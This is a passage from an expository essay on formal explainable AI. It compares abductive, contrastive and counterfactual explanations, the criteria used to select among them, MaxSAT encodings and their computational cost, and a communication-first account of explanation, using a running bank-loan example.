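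Ignatiev and colleagues want to keep the terms "CXp" and "counterfactual explanation" separate, because a CXp only makes a different decision possible, while a counterfactual explanation should guarantee it. In their toy classifier, "(*x₁* and *x₂*) or *x₃*", the instance (1, 0, 0) has two CXps, {2} and {3}. Changing *x₂* works only if *x₁* stays at 1, while changing *x₃* works whatever the other values are. The same problem can arise when a bank refuses an unsecured loan to a homeowner with heavy debts, a short credit history and no bankruptcy. {D} is a CXp, so the bank might tell the applicant that the debts made the difference. The applicant then sells the house to pay off the debts, moves into a rented flat and applies again. The bank refuses again, because the loan is unsecured, the credit history is short and the applicant now rents. The counterfactual explanation would have been to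 pay off the debts while still owning a home and avoiding bankruptcy.

To find these conditions, a program first computes a CXp and an altered instance that gets a different decision. It then computes an AXp for the altered instance that includes all the changed features. The other features in that AXp have to stay fixed. In the homeowner's case, the altered applicant has no heavy debts, and the AXp is "no heavy debts, owns a home, no bankruptcy", which guarantees the loan.

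Ignatiev and colleagues prove that CXps and counterfactual explanations always change the same sets of features. The two are therefore duplicates as lists of what to change, and the second term is worth keeping only because a counterfactual explanation also lists the features that must stay fixed. Across 3,755 predictions on 21 data sets, counterfactual explanations for tree ensembles changed two features on average and required about eight others to stay fixed. For neural networks, they changed two and fixed about 21. A CXp omits these fixed features, and so leaves out most of the conditions under which the advice is safe.

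Philosophers who follow Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis use "counterfactual" in yet another sense. For them, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in all the closest situations in which A is true. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to compute explanations of this kind, which requires finding every nearest instance with a different decision. One prediction had 17,697 such instances, and the program reached its five-minute limit on 428 of the 3,755 predictions.

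### What is abductive about an abductive explanation?

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction and induction. In Iser's summary, deduction derives a result from a known fact and a known rule, induction generalises a rule from facts and results, and abduction proposes a fact that would explain a known result under a known rule. For example, a neighbour who knows the bank's rule and hears that the bank refused somebody might guess by abduction, perhaps wrongly, that the person has heavy debts.

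A program that computes an AXp already has the applicant's features, the rule and the decision, and it proves that some of the features guarantee the decision. Calling this abduction makes some sense, because the program, like the neighbour, looks for facts that would yield a known result. But a reader who associates abduction with plausible guesses will underestimate how certain an AXp is.

The name "abductive explanation" (AXp) fits one use well. Iser wants scientists to train models on experimental data, extract explanations from the models and test them in new experiments. If a model trained on patient records predicts a disease, an AXp is certain as a statement about the model but only a hypothesis about the disease.

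### "Complete" and "sufficient"

Several research communities use these two words, each with its own definitions. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, uses both as they are defined in research on causal models, which represent how variables influence each other.

| Word | Used for | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | reasons for a decision (Darwiche and Hirth) | all the AXps, joined by "or" |
| Complete | importance scores for features | the scores add up to the total |
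| Complete | circuits in neural networks | removing any of the circuit's parts affects the circuit and the full model alike |
| Complete | answers to questions about AI (Karimi) | the answer matches the true causal model |
| Sufficient | AXps | the features guarantee the decision |
| Sufficient | selections of words | the model stays about as confident without the other words |
| Sufficient | a new set of feature values (Amgoud and Cooper) | the values would lead to a different decision |
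| Sufficient | the variables in a causal study (Karimi) | none of them share a hidden common cause |

Some of these conflict outright. Our applicant's complete reason is the bank's entire rule, U and (D or (S and (R or B))), while a complete set of importance scores may be five numbers with the right sum. Mothilal and colleagues doubt that such sums make sense when reasons are expressed in words, since several reasons can each be important and still be redundant together. They also test only sufficiency or necessity for each verdict, whereas researchers working with text usually measure both for every prediction.

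### When generality is just brevity

Iser lists minimality and generality as separate criteria. With yes-or-no features, they can be the same one. Each fixed feature halves the coverage, so if an explanation fixes *k* of *n* features, its coverage in the feature space is

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For a given classifier *n* is constant, so the coverage depends only on the length, and the most general explanation is always the shortest.

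Cooper and Amgoud compare coverage without counting instances, but their comparison also reduces to minimality if every combination of values is possible. One explanation then covers everything that another covers exactly when its conditions are all among the other's. If the broader explanation had a condition that the narrower one lacked, changing only that feature in an instance both cover would produce an instance that only the narrower one covers, which is a contradiction. Comparing coverage therefore selects the subset-minimal explanations, and counting the instances covered, over yes-or-no features, selects the cardinality-minimal ones.

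The link between length and the size of the coverage holds because every condition excludes the same share of instances. It can break in several ways:

- *More values.* If an applicant's region has ten possible values, fixing it leaves a tenth of the feature space. Fixing two yes-or-no features leaves a quarter, so the longer explanation is more general.
- *Ranges.* "Over 20" and "over 70" are both single conditions on age, but they exclude very different numbers of people.
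- *Dependencies.* Suppose that only people who rent and have a short credit history ever have heavy debts. {U, D} then covers two possible instances, while {U, S, R} covers four, including those two.
- *Data sets.* Among past applicants, {U, S, R} covers more people than the shorter {U, D}.

Iser defines generality over a data set, which makes it a separate criterion. Izza and colleagues measure it over the feature space, but they tested numerical features and ranges, where an explanation's length can be a poor guide to its coverage. If the features were yes-or-no and every combination were possible, their search for the most general explanation would amount to a search for the shortest.

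### Anomaly as generality in reverse

Iser's generality and anomaly both count the data points that a condition explains, so each ranking is the other upside down. Including both in one program adds nothing. If the program rewards each data point with a weight *g* for generality and penalises it with a weight *a* for anomaly, an explanation that covers *N* data points scores

*gN* − *aN* = (*g* − *a*)*N*.

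The program behaves as if it had only one of the two criteria, and if the weights are equal, coverage has no effect. Iser's warning about the most probable explanation may belong on this scale too. If "probable" means that the cited condition is common, avoiding the most probable explanation is another way of preferring anomaly.

This duplication comes from the formal definitions, not the psychology behind them. Hilton and Slugoski's participants looked for a condition that departs from the normal case, not for a combination that few people share. Suppose a second bank refuses everyone with a court judgment against them, and also everyone who is both self-employed and renting. Of its 1,000 applicants, 100 have a judgment, 180 are self-employed, 500 rent, and 90 are self-employed and rent. If an applicant has all three properties, the judgment is the more general explanation because it explains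 more refusals than the combination does. It is also the rarest single condition. So if we measure the rarity of each condition separately, the same explanation can be the best by both criteria.

AXps and CXps are also redundant because the complete list of one kind determines the complete list of the other, though a single AXp doesn't reveal any particular CXp. A decision tree can have exponentially many AXps for one decision, but Darwiche and Ji prove that it has at most as many CXps as it has leaves that give a different decision. Listing a tree's CXps may therefore be far easier than listing its AXps.

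### One theory or several?

If so many notions overlap, a single theory could perhaps replace them. Watson and colleagues took a step towards one by defining sufficiency and necessity as two conditional probabilities and using them to compare tools as different as SHAP, Anchors and DiCE.

Bassan and colleagues define both sufficient and contrastive reasons as a smallest set of features *S* whose value *v*(*S*), between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold δ. For sufficient reasons, *v*(*S*) is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in *S* are fixed and the others vary. For contrastive reasons, it is the probability that the decision changes when the features in *S* vary and the others are fixed. To explain the model as a whole, one can average either probability over all inputs and use the average as *v*(*S*).

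This common form makes it easier to see which explanations are hard to compute. Adding a feature never lowers the averaged values, but it sometimes lowers the values for single decisions. As a result, if a data set supplies the probabilities, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes polynomial time for a whole model but is NP-hard for a single decision.

The two definitions share a form, but setting δ = 1 gives back the strict definition only for sufficient reasons, although Bassan and colleagues write that it does so for both. A CXp requires only that some change alters the decision, so any probability above zero is enough. If our applicant's debts and credit history vary at random, each being good or bad with equal probability, the bank lends in one case out of four, so {D, S} is a CXp. With δ = 1, no set would qualify, because one of the random outcomes is always the original applicant,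 whom the bank refused.

Karimi proposes a different kind of unification, in which all of explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Karimi sorts the field's questions into six types, which concern the data, the workings of the model or a particular decision, and presents two theorems. The first is that anyone who knows the true causal model can answer all six types of question accurately and completely. The second is that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one in any equation or probability will get at least one answer wrong.

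The theorems establish less than they seem to, because their conclusion follows easily from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and the second theorem assumes that the six types of question can tell any two models apart. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers rarely have but can try to approach. That is a reasonable defence of causal models as a standard of correctness, but it doesn't help us choose which explanation to present. In the loan example we know exactly how the five properties produce the decision, and there are still three AXps to choose from. Karimi also accepts that the right level of detail depends on the person asking, and mentions the objection that causal models don't handle well questions like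 what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently.

Others think that no single theory will do. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what people want to do with them:

- *Diagnostic* explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms.
- *Explication* explanations make an output understandable.
- *Expectation* explanations provide stable generalisations about how the model behaves.
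- *Role* explanations justify using the model in its social setting.

Each kind has its own standard of success, and Yao argues that none can replace another, just as an account of the electrons in a processor can't replace an account of what the program does. A bank that published its rule would help applicants predict its decisions, but publishing the rule wouldn't justify refusing people because they rent.

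Amgoud and Cooper give plurality some mathematical support. They list nine properties one might want in a method for explaining how a decision could have been different, and prove that certain combinations are impossible. For example, no method can always provide an explanation, draw it only from the instance's own features, and guarantee that changing those features alters the decision. The friend at the cinema is a case where no set of features gives that guarantee. They identify five types of explanation that satisfy different combinations of the properties.

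But their results also support Iser's complaint. Nearly all the existing methods they examined belong to one of the five types. These methods look for the nearest instance with a different decision, and differ mainly in how they measure distance. Three of the five types were new. The field could therefore merge the names for variants of one idea and still keep several kinds of explanation.

### Does coherence judge the explanation or the model?

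Thagard thought that people accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe. Some evaluations of explanation tools therefore include coherence with background knowledge as a criterion. Iser rejects this criterion for exact methods. If a program has proved that certain features guarantee a decision and the result clashes with what we know, the fault must lie in the model, so coherence tests the model rather than the explanation. Iser allows the test for tools that only estimate, such as Anchors, because the tool itself may be wrong.

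The argument holds only if the program has translated the model into logic correctly, as Iser acknowledges. It also omits the feature space as a source of strange results. An AXp for a loan decision might include the applicant's age only to rule out a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A bank clerk would rightly find that odd, but the model may still treat every real applicant sensibly.

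A bigger limitation of Iser's argument is that it is about whether an explanation is true, while a system designer usually has to choose among several true ones. According to Yao, whether an explanation is factually right is independent of whether it helps somebody understand. That is why teachers start with Newtonian physics although it is only approximately true. Mothilal and colleagues describe a similar tension between faithfulness to the model and plausibility to people. A copy of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could understand it. They add that people disagree about what is toxic, so there may be no single set of beliefs for an explanation to fit.

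Coherence can therefore help to select an explanation even if it can't refute one, but selecting for it can hide explanations that an auditor needs to see. Suppose the bank's classifier also refused everyone from a certain postcode, and our applicant lived there. The debts together with the unsecured loan would guarantee the refusal, and so would the postcode alone. Most people would find the debts the more sensible explanation, and a program that selected for coherence would report them every time. It would report the postcode only for applicants from that area who had no other bad marks. An auditor would do better to look first at the explanations that make the least sense.

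## What happens when the criteria disagree, and can a program settle it?

If the bank applied one criterion at a time to the refused loan, it would arrive at four different explanations, all of them correct:

| Criterion | Explanation | What the applicant learns | What the applicant doesn't learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | {U} | Pledging property would have secured the loan | The bank lends to most people who ask for unsecured loans |
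| Minimality | {U, D} | Nobody with heavy debts gets an unsecured loan | Paying off the debts would not be enough |
| Generality over past applicants | {U, S, R} | Nobody who rents and has a short credit history gets an unsecured loan | Buying a home would not be enough |
| Anomaly | {U, S, B} | Nobody with a recent bankruptcy and a short credit history gets an unsecured loan | The bank would have refused without the bankruptcy too |

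Contrast is missing from the table because the explanation it favors depends on the foil. Preferring necessary features doesn't help the bank choose among the three AXps, since U belongs to all of them. Citing U alone gives up the guarantee that the cited features suffice for the decision, but {U} is the only explanation in the table limited to a change that would have altered the decision.

### Choosing by accident

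Programs that compute AXps already make this choice, usually without anyone having decided how. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2022), Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues use the deletion algorithm, the standard method of trying to drop each feature in turn. The order of the features determines which AXp is left at the end:

| Step | Order B, R, S, D, U | Order D, R, B, S, U |
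| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | drop B | drop D |
| 2 | drop R | drop R |
| 3 | drop S | keep B |
| 4 | keep D | keep S |
| 5 | keep U | keep U |
| Result | {U, D} | {U, S, B} |

If the bank's database happens to list the features as U, D, S, R, B and the program follows that order, the applicant will hear about the bankruptcy. Of the 120 possible orders, 70 lead to {U, D} and 25 to each of the other two AXps. A program that picked an order at random would therefore cite the bankruptcy as often as the renting, although {U, S, R} covers 300 past applicants and {U, S, B} covers only five.

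Testing every feature separately and then dropping all the superfluous ones together doesn't work. Once the program has dropped the debts, it can drop either the renting or the bankruptcy, but not both. Boumazouza and colleagues point out this problem for neural networks and avoid it by calculating a limit on the joint effect of a group of features. Their program can then drop many features at once, starting with those that seem least likely to break the guarantee. It no longer depends on a fixed order, but it still doesn't choose by any of the criteria in the table.

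The order can also express a preference among features. If somebody sorts the features from least to most wanted, the deletion algorithm leaves out the least wanted feature whenever there is a valid explanation without it, then does the same for the next feature, and so on. The second order in the table would therefore suit somebody who wants to avoid mentioning debts whenever possible. Sorting the features requires no extra checks. But an order of single features can't express a preference for the shortest explanation, or for the one that fits the most applicants, because length and coverage are properties of whole combinations of features.

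### Writing the criteria into the search

Iser proposes to make the choice deliberately by treating it as a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. A MaxSAT problem has yes-or-no variables and two kinds of conditions on them. A solution must meet every hard condition. Each soft condition has a weight, and the solver looks for the solution that maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions it meets. In Iser's proposal, the hard conditions would describe the model and the guarantee, and the soft conditions would express the criteria.

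Iser doesn't write out an encoding, but the loan example is small enough to do so. Let the variables *u*, *d*, *s*, *r* and *b* be "yes" if the explanation includes the corresponding feature. To guarantee the refusal, the explanation has to block every way of getting the loan, which gives three hard conditions:

- *u* (otherwise the applicant might have pledged property);
- *d* or *s* (otherwise they might have had no heavy debts and a longer credit history);
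- *d* or *r* or *b* (otherwise they might have had no heavy debts, a home of their own and no bankruptcy).

These are the three CXps again, since an explanation guarantees the decision exactly when it shares a feature with each of them.

To encode minimality, one adds five soft conditions, "not *u*", "not *d*" and so on, each with a weight of 1. {U, D} meets three of them, and {U, S, R} and {U, S, B} each meet two, so the solver returns {U, D}.

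To measure generality, the program needs another variable for each of the 1,000 past applicants, set to "yes" if the explanation covers that person. A hard condition allows "yes" only if the explanation includes no feature that the person lacks. Each "yes" earns one point, and {U, S, R} scores highest with 300 points.

For anomaly, each "no" earns a point instead, which requires two more rules. The first makes the variable "yes" whenever the explanation covers the person. Without it, the solver could get every point by setting all 1,000 variables to "no". The second forbids superfluous features, because adding features can now raise the score. For example, the explanation may include the bankruptcy only if it leaves out the debts and the renting, since either would make the bankruptcy superfluous.

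A single decision tree needs at most one hard condition for each leaf that gives a different decision, so the conditions stay manageable. In an ensemble, the trees' scores combine in too many ways to list. The guarantee requires that no instance with the chosen values gets another decision, whereas a MaxSAT solver searches for one solution. Programs can therefore alternate between proposing an explanation and looking for a counterexample, as in the search for the most general explanation, and add a hard condition for each counterexample they find.

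Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) use a MaxSAT solver only to check whether a proposed explanation guarantees the prediction. They explain boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree adds to or subtracts from the score of one class, and the class with the highest total is the prediction. The solver fixes the features in the explanation and finds the instance in which a rival class scores highest relative to the predicted one. If no rival can reach the predicted class's score, the explanation guarantees the prediction.

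In their example, a small ensemble classifies an iris as setosa. With only the petal length fixed at 1.4 cm, setosa scores 0.723, while the other two species can score at most 0.641 and −0.416, so the petal length alone is enough to guarantee the prediction. It is also the only AXp, so this example doesn't require a choice between explanations.

The method has since spread to other ensembles. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives a common encoding for boosted trees and for random forests with equal or weighted votes. The encoding can be used to find the shortest explanation as well as an arbitrary AXp.

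### Weights, priorities and thresholds

Once there are several criteria, somebody has to decide how to combine them. With a *weighted sum*, the bank needs an exchange rate between them. Suppose an explanation earns *g* points for each past applicant it covers and loses *m* points for each feature. The scores are

{U, D}: 120*g* − 2*m*

{U, S, R}: 300*g* − 3*m*

so the shorter explanation wins only if *m* is more than 180 times *g*. In other words, saving the applicant one feature has to be worth more than covering 180 people. With equal weights, the program chooses {U, S, R}. But if it measures coverage as a share of all applicants, 0.12 and 0.3, equal weights lead to {U, D}. The result has changed although nobody's preferences have.

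Weighted sums can also rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose three explanations have two, three and four features and cover 120, 200 and 300 applicants, respectively. The middle one beats the shortest only if *m* is less than 80*g*, and beats the longest only if *m* is more than 100*g*. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the program never chooses the middle explanation, even though neither of the others is both shorter and more general.

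Under *strict priority*, the program finds the best explanations by the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties, so it needs no exchange rate between the criteria. This works well if the first criterion often produces ties, as length does. If our applicant had no heavy debts, {U, S, R} and {U, S, B} would tie at three features, and generality could decide between them. If generality comes first, ties are rare, so the later criteria hardly ever matter. The program would choose a much longer explanation to cover one more applicant.

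Iser suggests shortening the list with *thresholds*. Requiring at most three features and at least 100 past applicants leaves {U, D} and {U, S, R}. Requiring at most two features and at least 200 past applicants leaves nothing, so the bank also has to decide which requirement to relax first.

The most cautious method discards an explanation only if another is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one. Economists call the remaining explanations the *Pareto front*. If the bank uses length and generality, this method discards {U, S, B} because {U, D} is shorter and covers more applicants. If the bank adds anomaly, the method keeps {U, S, B} because it covers the fewest applicants, and the bank is left with all three AXps. When generality and anomaly are both criteria, no explanation can eliminate another that covers a different number of applicants.

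For a lender, limiting the explanation's length and then ranking the criteria in strict order seems easier to defend than a weighted sum, because the bank can state each step in words and an applicant can object to it. But each method lets whoever sets it up influence what applicants hear. For example, a bank that wanted to avoid discussing its treatment of renters could put anomaly first, and the solver would correctly prove that {U, S, B} is the best explanation under that ordering.

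### Letting users state their preferences

The person who receives the explanation could set the preferences instead. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) argues that the quality of an explanation often depends on that person, and proposes four ways to describe what they want:

- a list of features that the explanation may use;
- a constraint that the explanation must satisfy;
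- a ranking of features in layers, where no number of features from one layer can make up for a feature from another;
- a weight for each feature, which the program adds up.

These preferences mostly concern features, not criteria such as generality. An applicant who already knows that bankruptcy is bad for their credit could exclude explanations that include it, which leaves {U, D} and {U, S, R}. If they accept only explanations without the type of loan, the program finds none, so they learn that the type of loan was necessary.

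The paper also suggests using the list of permitted features to exclude protected characteristics, which may reflect a biased decision. That seems unwise if the decision has another explanation. In the earlier example of a bank that also refuses everyone from a certain postcode, the filtered program would report the debts and hide the discrimination. It would be safer to run the program both with and without the filter.

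The first three kinds of preference take little computation to apply to majoritary reasons, which are explanations that alone guarantee the prediction in more than half of a forest's trees. Adding weights makes the problem NP-hard, and the researchers use a MaxSAT solver for it. In their experiments, an instance could have far fewer preferred reasons than reasons overall, so a person might be able to read all the preferred ones.

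Answer set programming is another way to state preferences. The user writes logical rules that describe an acceptable solution, and a solver finds the solutions. Takemura and Inoue used it to let people specify constraints and preferences for the rules that explain a tree ensemble, but those explanatory rules have no guarantee.

In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) compute explanations that do have one. They name flexibility in expressing user preferences as an advantage over SAT-based programs. SAT is the plain version of MaxSAT, with hard conditions only. But the only preference in the programs they print is for including as many or as few conditions as possible. Users would still have to add preferences such as generality or anomaly.

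They compared their method with PyXAI, a SAT-based program, on 20 data sets, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. For random forests of 100 trees, PyXAI always found a sufficient reason, while the new method did so in 58% of cases. The new method always found a contrastive explanation, while PyXAI did so in 61% of cases. PyXAI finished listing all majoritary reasons for only 0.4% of instances, and the new method for only 6.4%. On a standard data set about incomes, the completed lists averaged about 72,000 reasons, so a program that has to list every reason before selecting will usually run out of time.

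### What the search costs

One counterexample is enough to refute a proposed guarantee for a tree ensemble, but nobody knows a short way to confirm one in every case. Computer scientists call such problems co-NP-complete if they are among the hardest of their kind. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare single decision trees with ensembles:

| Question | One decision tree | Tree ensemble |
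| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this set of features guarantee the decision? | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features alter the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do at most *k* features guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ, the class in the bottom right corner, came up earlier with random forests, and most computer scientists believe it is harder than co-NP. Bassan and colleagues also found a gap in an earlier proof of the result in that corner and supplied a new proof.

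Ensembles of trees are hard to explain even when each tree has a fixed small size, but using only a few trees removes the difficulty. A bank that wants explainable decisions would therefore do better to limit the number of trees than their size. This doesn't carry over to linear models, which add up weighted features, because combining just two of them makes the problems hard.

Finding one AXp requires one check per feature. With *K* classes, each check takes up to *K* − 1 calls to the solver, one for each rival class. The loan example needs five calls, and a 784-pixel picture of a digit needs up to 784 × 9 = 7,056. Each call may be slow, but the number of calls stays manageable.

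Selecting by length or coverage loses this advantage. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* proves that requiring an explanation to cover enough reference instances raises the problem to the same level of complexity as finding the shortest explanation. It also gives an algorithm for covering as many reference instances as possible, which is close to what Iser means by generality. The basic algorithm was quite efficient in experiments, so ordinary forests may be easier to handle than the worst-case result implies.

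Even an explanation that is only nearly the shortest can still be hard to find. In their 2026 paper on unifying explanations, Bassan and colleagues study explanations that allow exceptions. When the goal is to explain a whole model over a fixed data set, an efficient program can find an explanation guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the shortest length. For a single decision, they prove that no efficient program can guarantee this for any constant factor, under standard complexity assumptions.

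Recent running times show what the methods can handle in practice. Those in the table come from Ignatiev and colleagues' paper on counterfactual explanations, from *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026), and from Boumazouza and colleagues. All three teams used ordinary Apple computers, though not the same model.

| Source | Model | Explanation | Average time |
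| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | Boosted trees for tables, 50 per class | one AXp | 1.5 seconds |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | Neural networks for tables, 273 to 1,121 parameters | one counterfactual explanation | 0.3 seconds |
| Hu and colleagues | Boosted trees for digits, 10,000 to 15,000 paths | one AXp | 48 to 86 minutes |
| Hu and colleagues | Rule ensembles for digits, 15,000 to 20,000 rules | one AXp | 38 to 87 minutes |
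| Hu and colleagues | The same rule ensembles, weights rounded to two decimals | one AXp | 9 to 27 minutes |
| Hu and colleagues | The same rule ensembles, weights rounded to one decimal | one AXp | 13 to 33 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Neural networks for digits and traffic signs | one AXp for small changes to the pixels | 9 to 138 seconds |

(The ranges are averages for different models. Some runs for digits didn't finish within two hours, and the averages for those models leave them out.)

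A rule ensemble resembles boosted trees, but its parts are separate rules, such as "if the petal is at most 2.45 cm long, add 0.38 to the score for setosa". The MaxSAT method computes the largest lead a rival class can have, while the faster method uses the solver only to check whether the rival can tie, which is easier. The faster method requires whole numbers, so Hu and colleagues round the weights. Most of the speed-up comes from rounding to one decimal instead of two, because smaller numbers make the solver's formulas much more compact.

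A bank with a few dozen features could explain each refusal within seconds, and would probably have time to compare several explanations. Images are much harder. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a deeper image network, ResNet-2B, but without the final step that ensures no unnecessary pixels remain. None of these methods works at anything near the scale of large language models, which have billions of parameters.

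### Proofs about the wrong thing

Iser emphasises that modern solvers can produce a certificate for their answer, which separate, formally verified software can check. This protects against bugs in the solver, but not against mistakes in the encoding. Suppose a programmer forgot the rule that makes an applicant's variable "yes" whenever the explanation covers them. A search for the most anomalous explanation could then set all the variables to "no", so every AXp would get the same score. The solver might return {U, S, R}, the most common one, with a valid certificate that nothing scores higher. The mistake would be hard to notice because {U, S, R} does guarantee the refusal.

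Such mistakes matter in practice. Takemura and colleagues used PyXAI as the baseline to outperform, but later the same year Hu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of what they call documented implementation defects.

Rounding causes a different problem, because the proof then applies to the rounded model. Rounding to one decimal lowered the accuracy of the rule ensembles that classify digits by between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the rounded and original versions must disagree on some images. Rounding to two decimals hardly changed the accuracy, but versions with equal accuracy can still disagree on some inputs, and a guarantee requires them to agree on every input. A company can avoid the problem by using the rounded model for its decisions too.

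Even with a flawless encoding, a solver can prove only that an explanation is the best by the chosen criterion. For example, it can prove that no valid explanation covers more past applicants than {U, S, R}. That helps a manager who wants to know whom the bank has been turning away, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

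## Does selecting by these criteria help the people who read the explanations?

A solver can prove that an explanation is the shortest or the most general, but finding out whether it helps people requires testing it on readers. Readers may like the explanation, understand the model better, or make better decisions, and none of these guarantees the others. An applicant might find a recent bankruptcy a satisfying reason for being refused a loan, yet still not know how to get one.

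Most of the psychology experiments behind these criteria measured something close to how much people liked an explanation. Lombrozo's participants picked the most satisfying explanation of an alien's symptoms, and participants in the experiments on norms rated how much someone had caused an outcome. They seldom had to use an explanation afterwards. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) suggests that the explanations people like best may not help them most. Its participants were most satisfied with rule-based explanations and found them the easiest to understand, but counterfactual explanations may have improved their performance more. No style significantly changed how confident they were in their decisions.

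### Who took the milk?

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard hold that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve their goals. On their account, preferences for short, general or unusual explanations arise because speakers try to be helpful.

In one of their examples, Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both of them took it, and he wants to confront whoever did. He asks Alice, who knows that both did. The table shows how good each of Bob's options would be for him:

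| Bob confronts | If only Charlie took it | If only Dana took it | If both took it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model has five steps:

1. A *literal listener* rules out every situation in which the message would be false, and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.
2. This listener takes the action with the highest expected reward.
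3. The speaker works out what the literal listener would do after each message. She picks the message with the highest value of *reward − cost*, where the reward is what the listener would actually get, and the cost is the effort of producing and understanding the message.
4. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why the speaker chose this message over the others, and then acts.
5. The goodness of the explanation is the pragmatic listener's reward minus the reward he would have got without any explanation.

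(The full model allows both people to choose imperfectly, but most of the paper's examples assume that they don't.)

Suppose Bob first thinks the three possibilities are equally likely. "Charlie took it" rules out only the case in which Dana acted alone. Confronting Charlie and confronting both then have the same expected reward, 0.5, so Bob picks one at random. Because both are actually guilty, his reward is 0 or 1, averaging 0.5. If Alice names both, he gets 1. She should therefore name both unless the penalty for the longer message exceeds the penalty for the shorter one by more than 0.5.

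Now suppose Dana often takes Bob's food and Charlie rarely does. Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that Dana alone took it, a 30% chance that both did and a 10% chance that Charlie alone did. After hearing "Charlie took it", he considers it three times as likely that both did it as that Charlie acted alone, so he confronts both. The short message now works as well as the long one, and is better if the long one takes any extra effort. Charlie is also the less usual culprit. "Dana took it" would be equally short but wouldn't help, because Bob would confront only Dana.

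| Bob's initial beliefs | Reward after "Charlie took it" | Reward after "Dana took it" | Reward after "Both took it" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dana is the usual culprit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth step can make a true explanation harmful. If Bob has no particular suspicion and long messages take little effort, he can assume that Alice would have named both culprits if there were two. When he hears only Charlie's name, he confronts only Charlie and gets 0. Without any explanation, he would have confronted both suspects, his best option under equal odds, and got 1. The true explanation "Charlie took it" therefore has a goodness of −1. The bank could do similar harm by citing {U, D}, because an applicant may reasonably assume that it would have mentioned any other obstacle.

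Citing a cause the listener already knows can also be useful, because the listener can learn from what the speaker leaves out. In another of the paper's examples, Bob has arrived late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. He knows that Charlie is cross about the lateness but wonders whether the birthday is also a reason. If he asks Alice why Charlie is cross and she replies "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday isn't the problem and that he needn't apologise for it. Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes this answer because Bob already knew he was late.

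### When a good criterion gives a bad answer

Harding and colleagues derive the preference for unusual causes from a case in which the speaker doesn't know why the listener is asking. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. Alice assumes he wants to be able to influence such fires. The paper models this as a *manipulation game*, in which Bob picks one factor and scores a point in every situation where changing that factor would change whether the house burns. Each situation is weighted by its probability.

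Suppose one house in ten is thatched and there is a drought 90% of the time. If a fire needs both conditions, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so the roof scores 0.9. Ending the drought makes a difference only to thatched houses, so the drought scores 0.1. Alice should therefore cite the roof, the rarer condition. If either condition is enough to cause a fire, the scores swap, and she should cite the drought. Icard and colleagues found the same reversal when Billy set off the motion detector.

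The derivation covers rare causes but doesn't by itself cover causes that break a rule, such as the professor who takes pens as often as everyone else. The rule would be useful to someone deciding whom to reprimand, and the model allows for decisions about responsibility, but the paper doesn't work out this case.

Once Alice knows what Bob needs, how rare a cause is may no longer matter. She should tell him about the roof if he is thinking of replacing his own thatched roof, and about the drought if he is thinking of moving to a wetter area, even if droughts are common.

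The preference for general explanations depends on the listener in the same way. A pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it's red" is more useful than "because it's scarlet" to somebody deciding which colours of target to buy, since the narrower answer suggests that crimson wouldn't work. The broader answer has no advantage for somebody who can only get scarlet targets.

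If this account is right, no fixed ranking of the criteria can be best for every reader. The best explanation of the same refusal is {U} for an applicant with a car to pledge, {D, S} for an applicant with nothing to pledge, and {U, S, R} for a manager who wants to know whom the bank mostly turns away. A bank that always puts brevity first would give all three {U, D}. That ranking could still be a sensible default if most of the bank's readers had similar needs.

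One objection is that a system rarely has much information about its listener. The bank's program has no data on whether an applicant owns a car or what they already believe about the bank's rule. Harding and colleagues offer two partial answers. The speaker can list the listener's possible needs and weight them by likelihood, or fall back on the manipulation game.

The fallback gives the refused applicant bad advice. If we use the bank's 1,000 past applicants as the possible situations, changing the debts would alter the decision for almost 600 of them, while changing the type of loan would alter it for at most 523, so the debts score higher in the game. But most of those 600 people got their loans and would have been refused if they had had heavy debts. Changing the debts alone would make no difference for the refused applicant. The advice is bad because the game scores each factor over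 all possible situations, regardless of which one the listener is in.

The paper's examples also assume that the speaker knows all the facts and wants only to help, but a bank has its own interests. The evidence for the account consists of worked examples and their agreement with earlier experiments, so it doesn't show that a program that selected explanations this way would help its users.

### How much to tell people about a song

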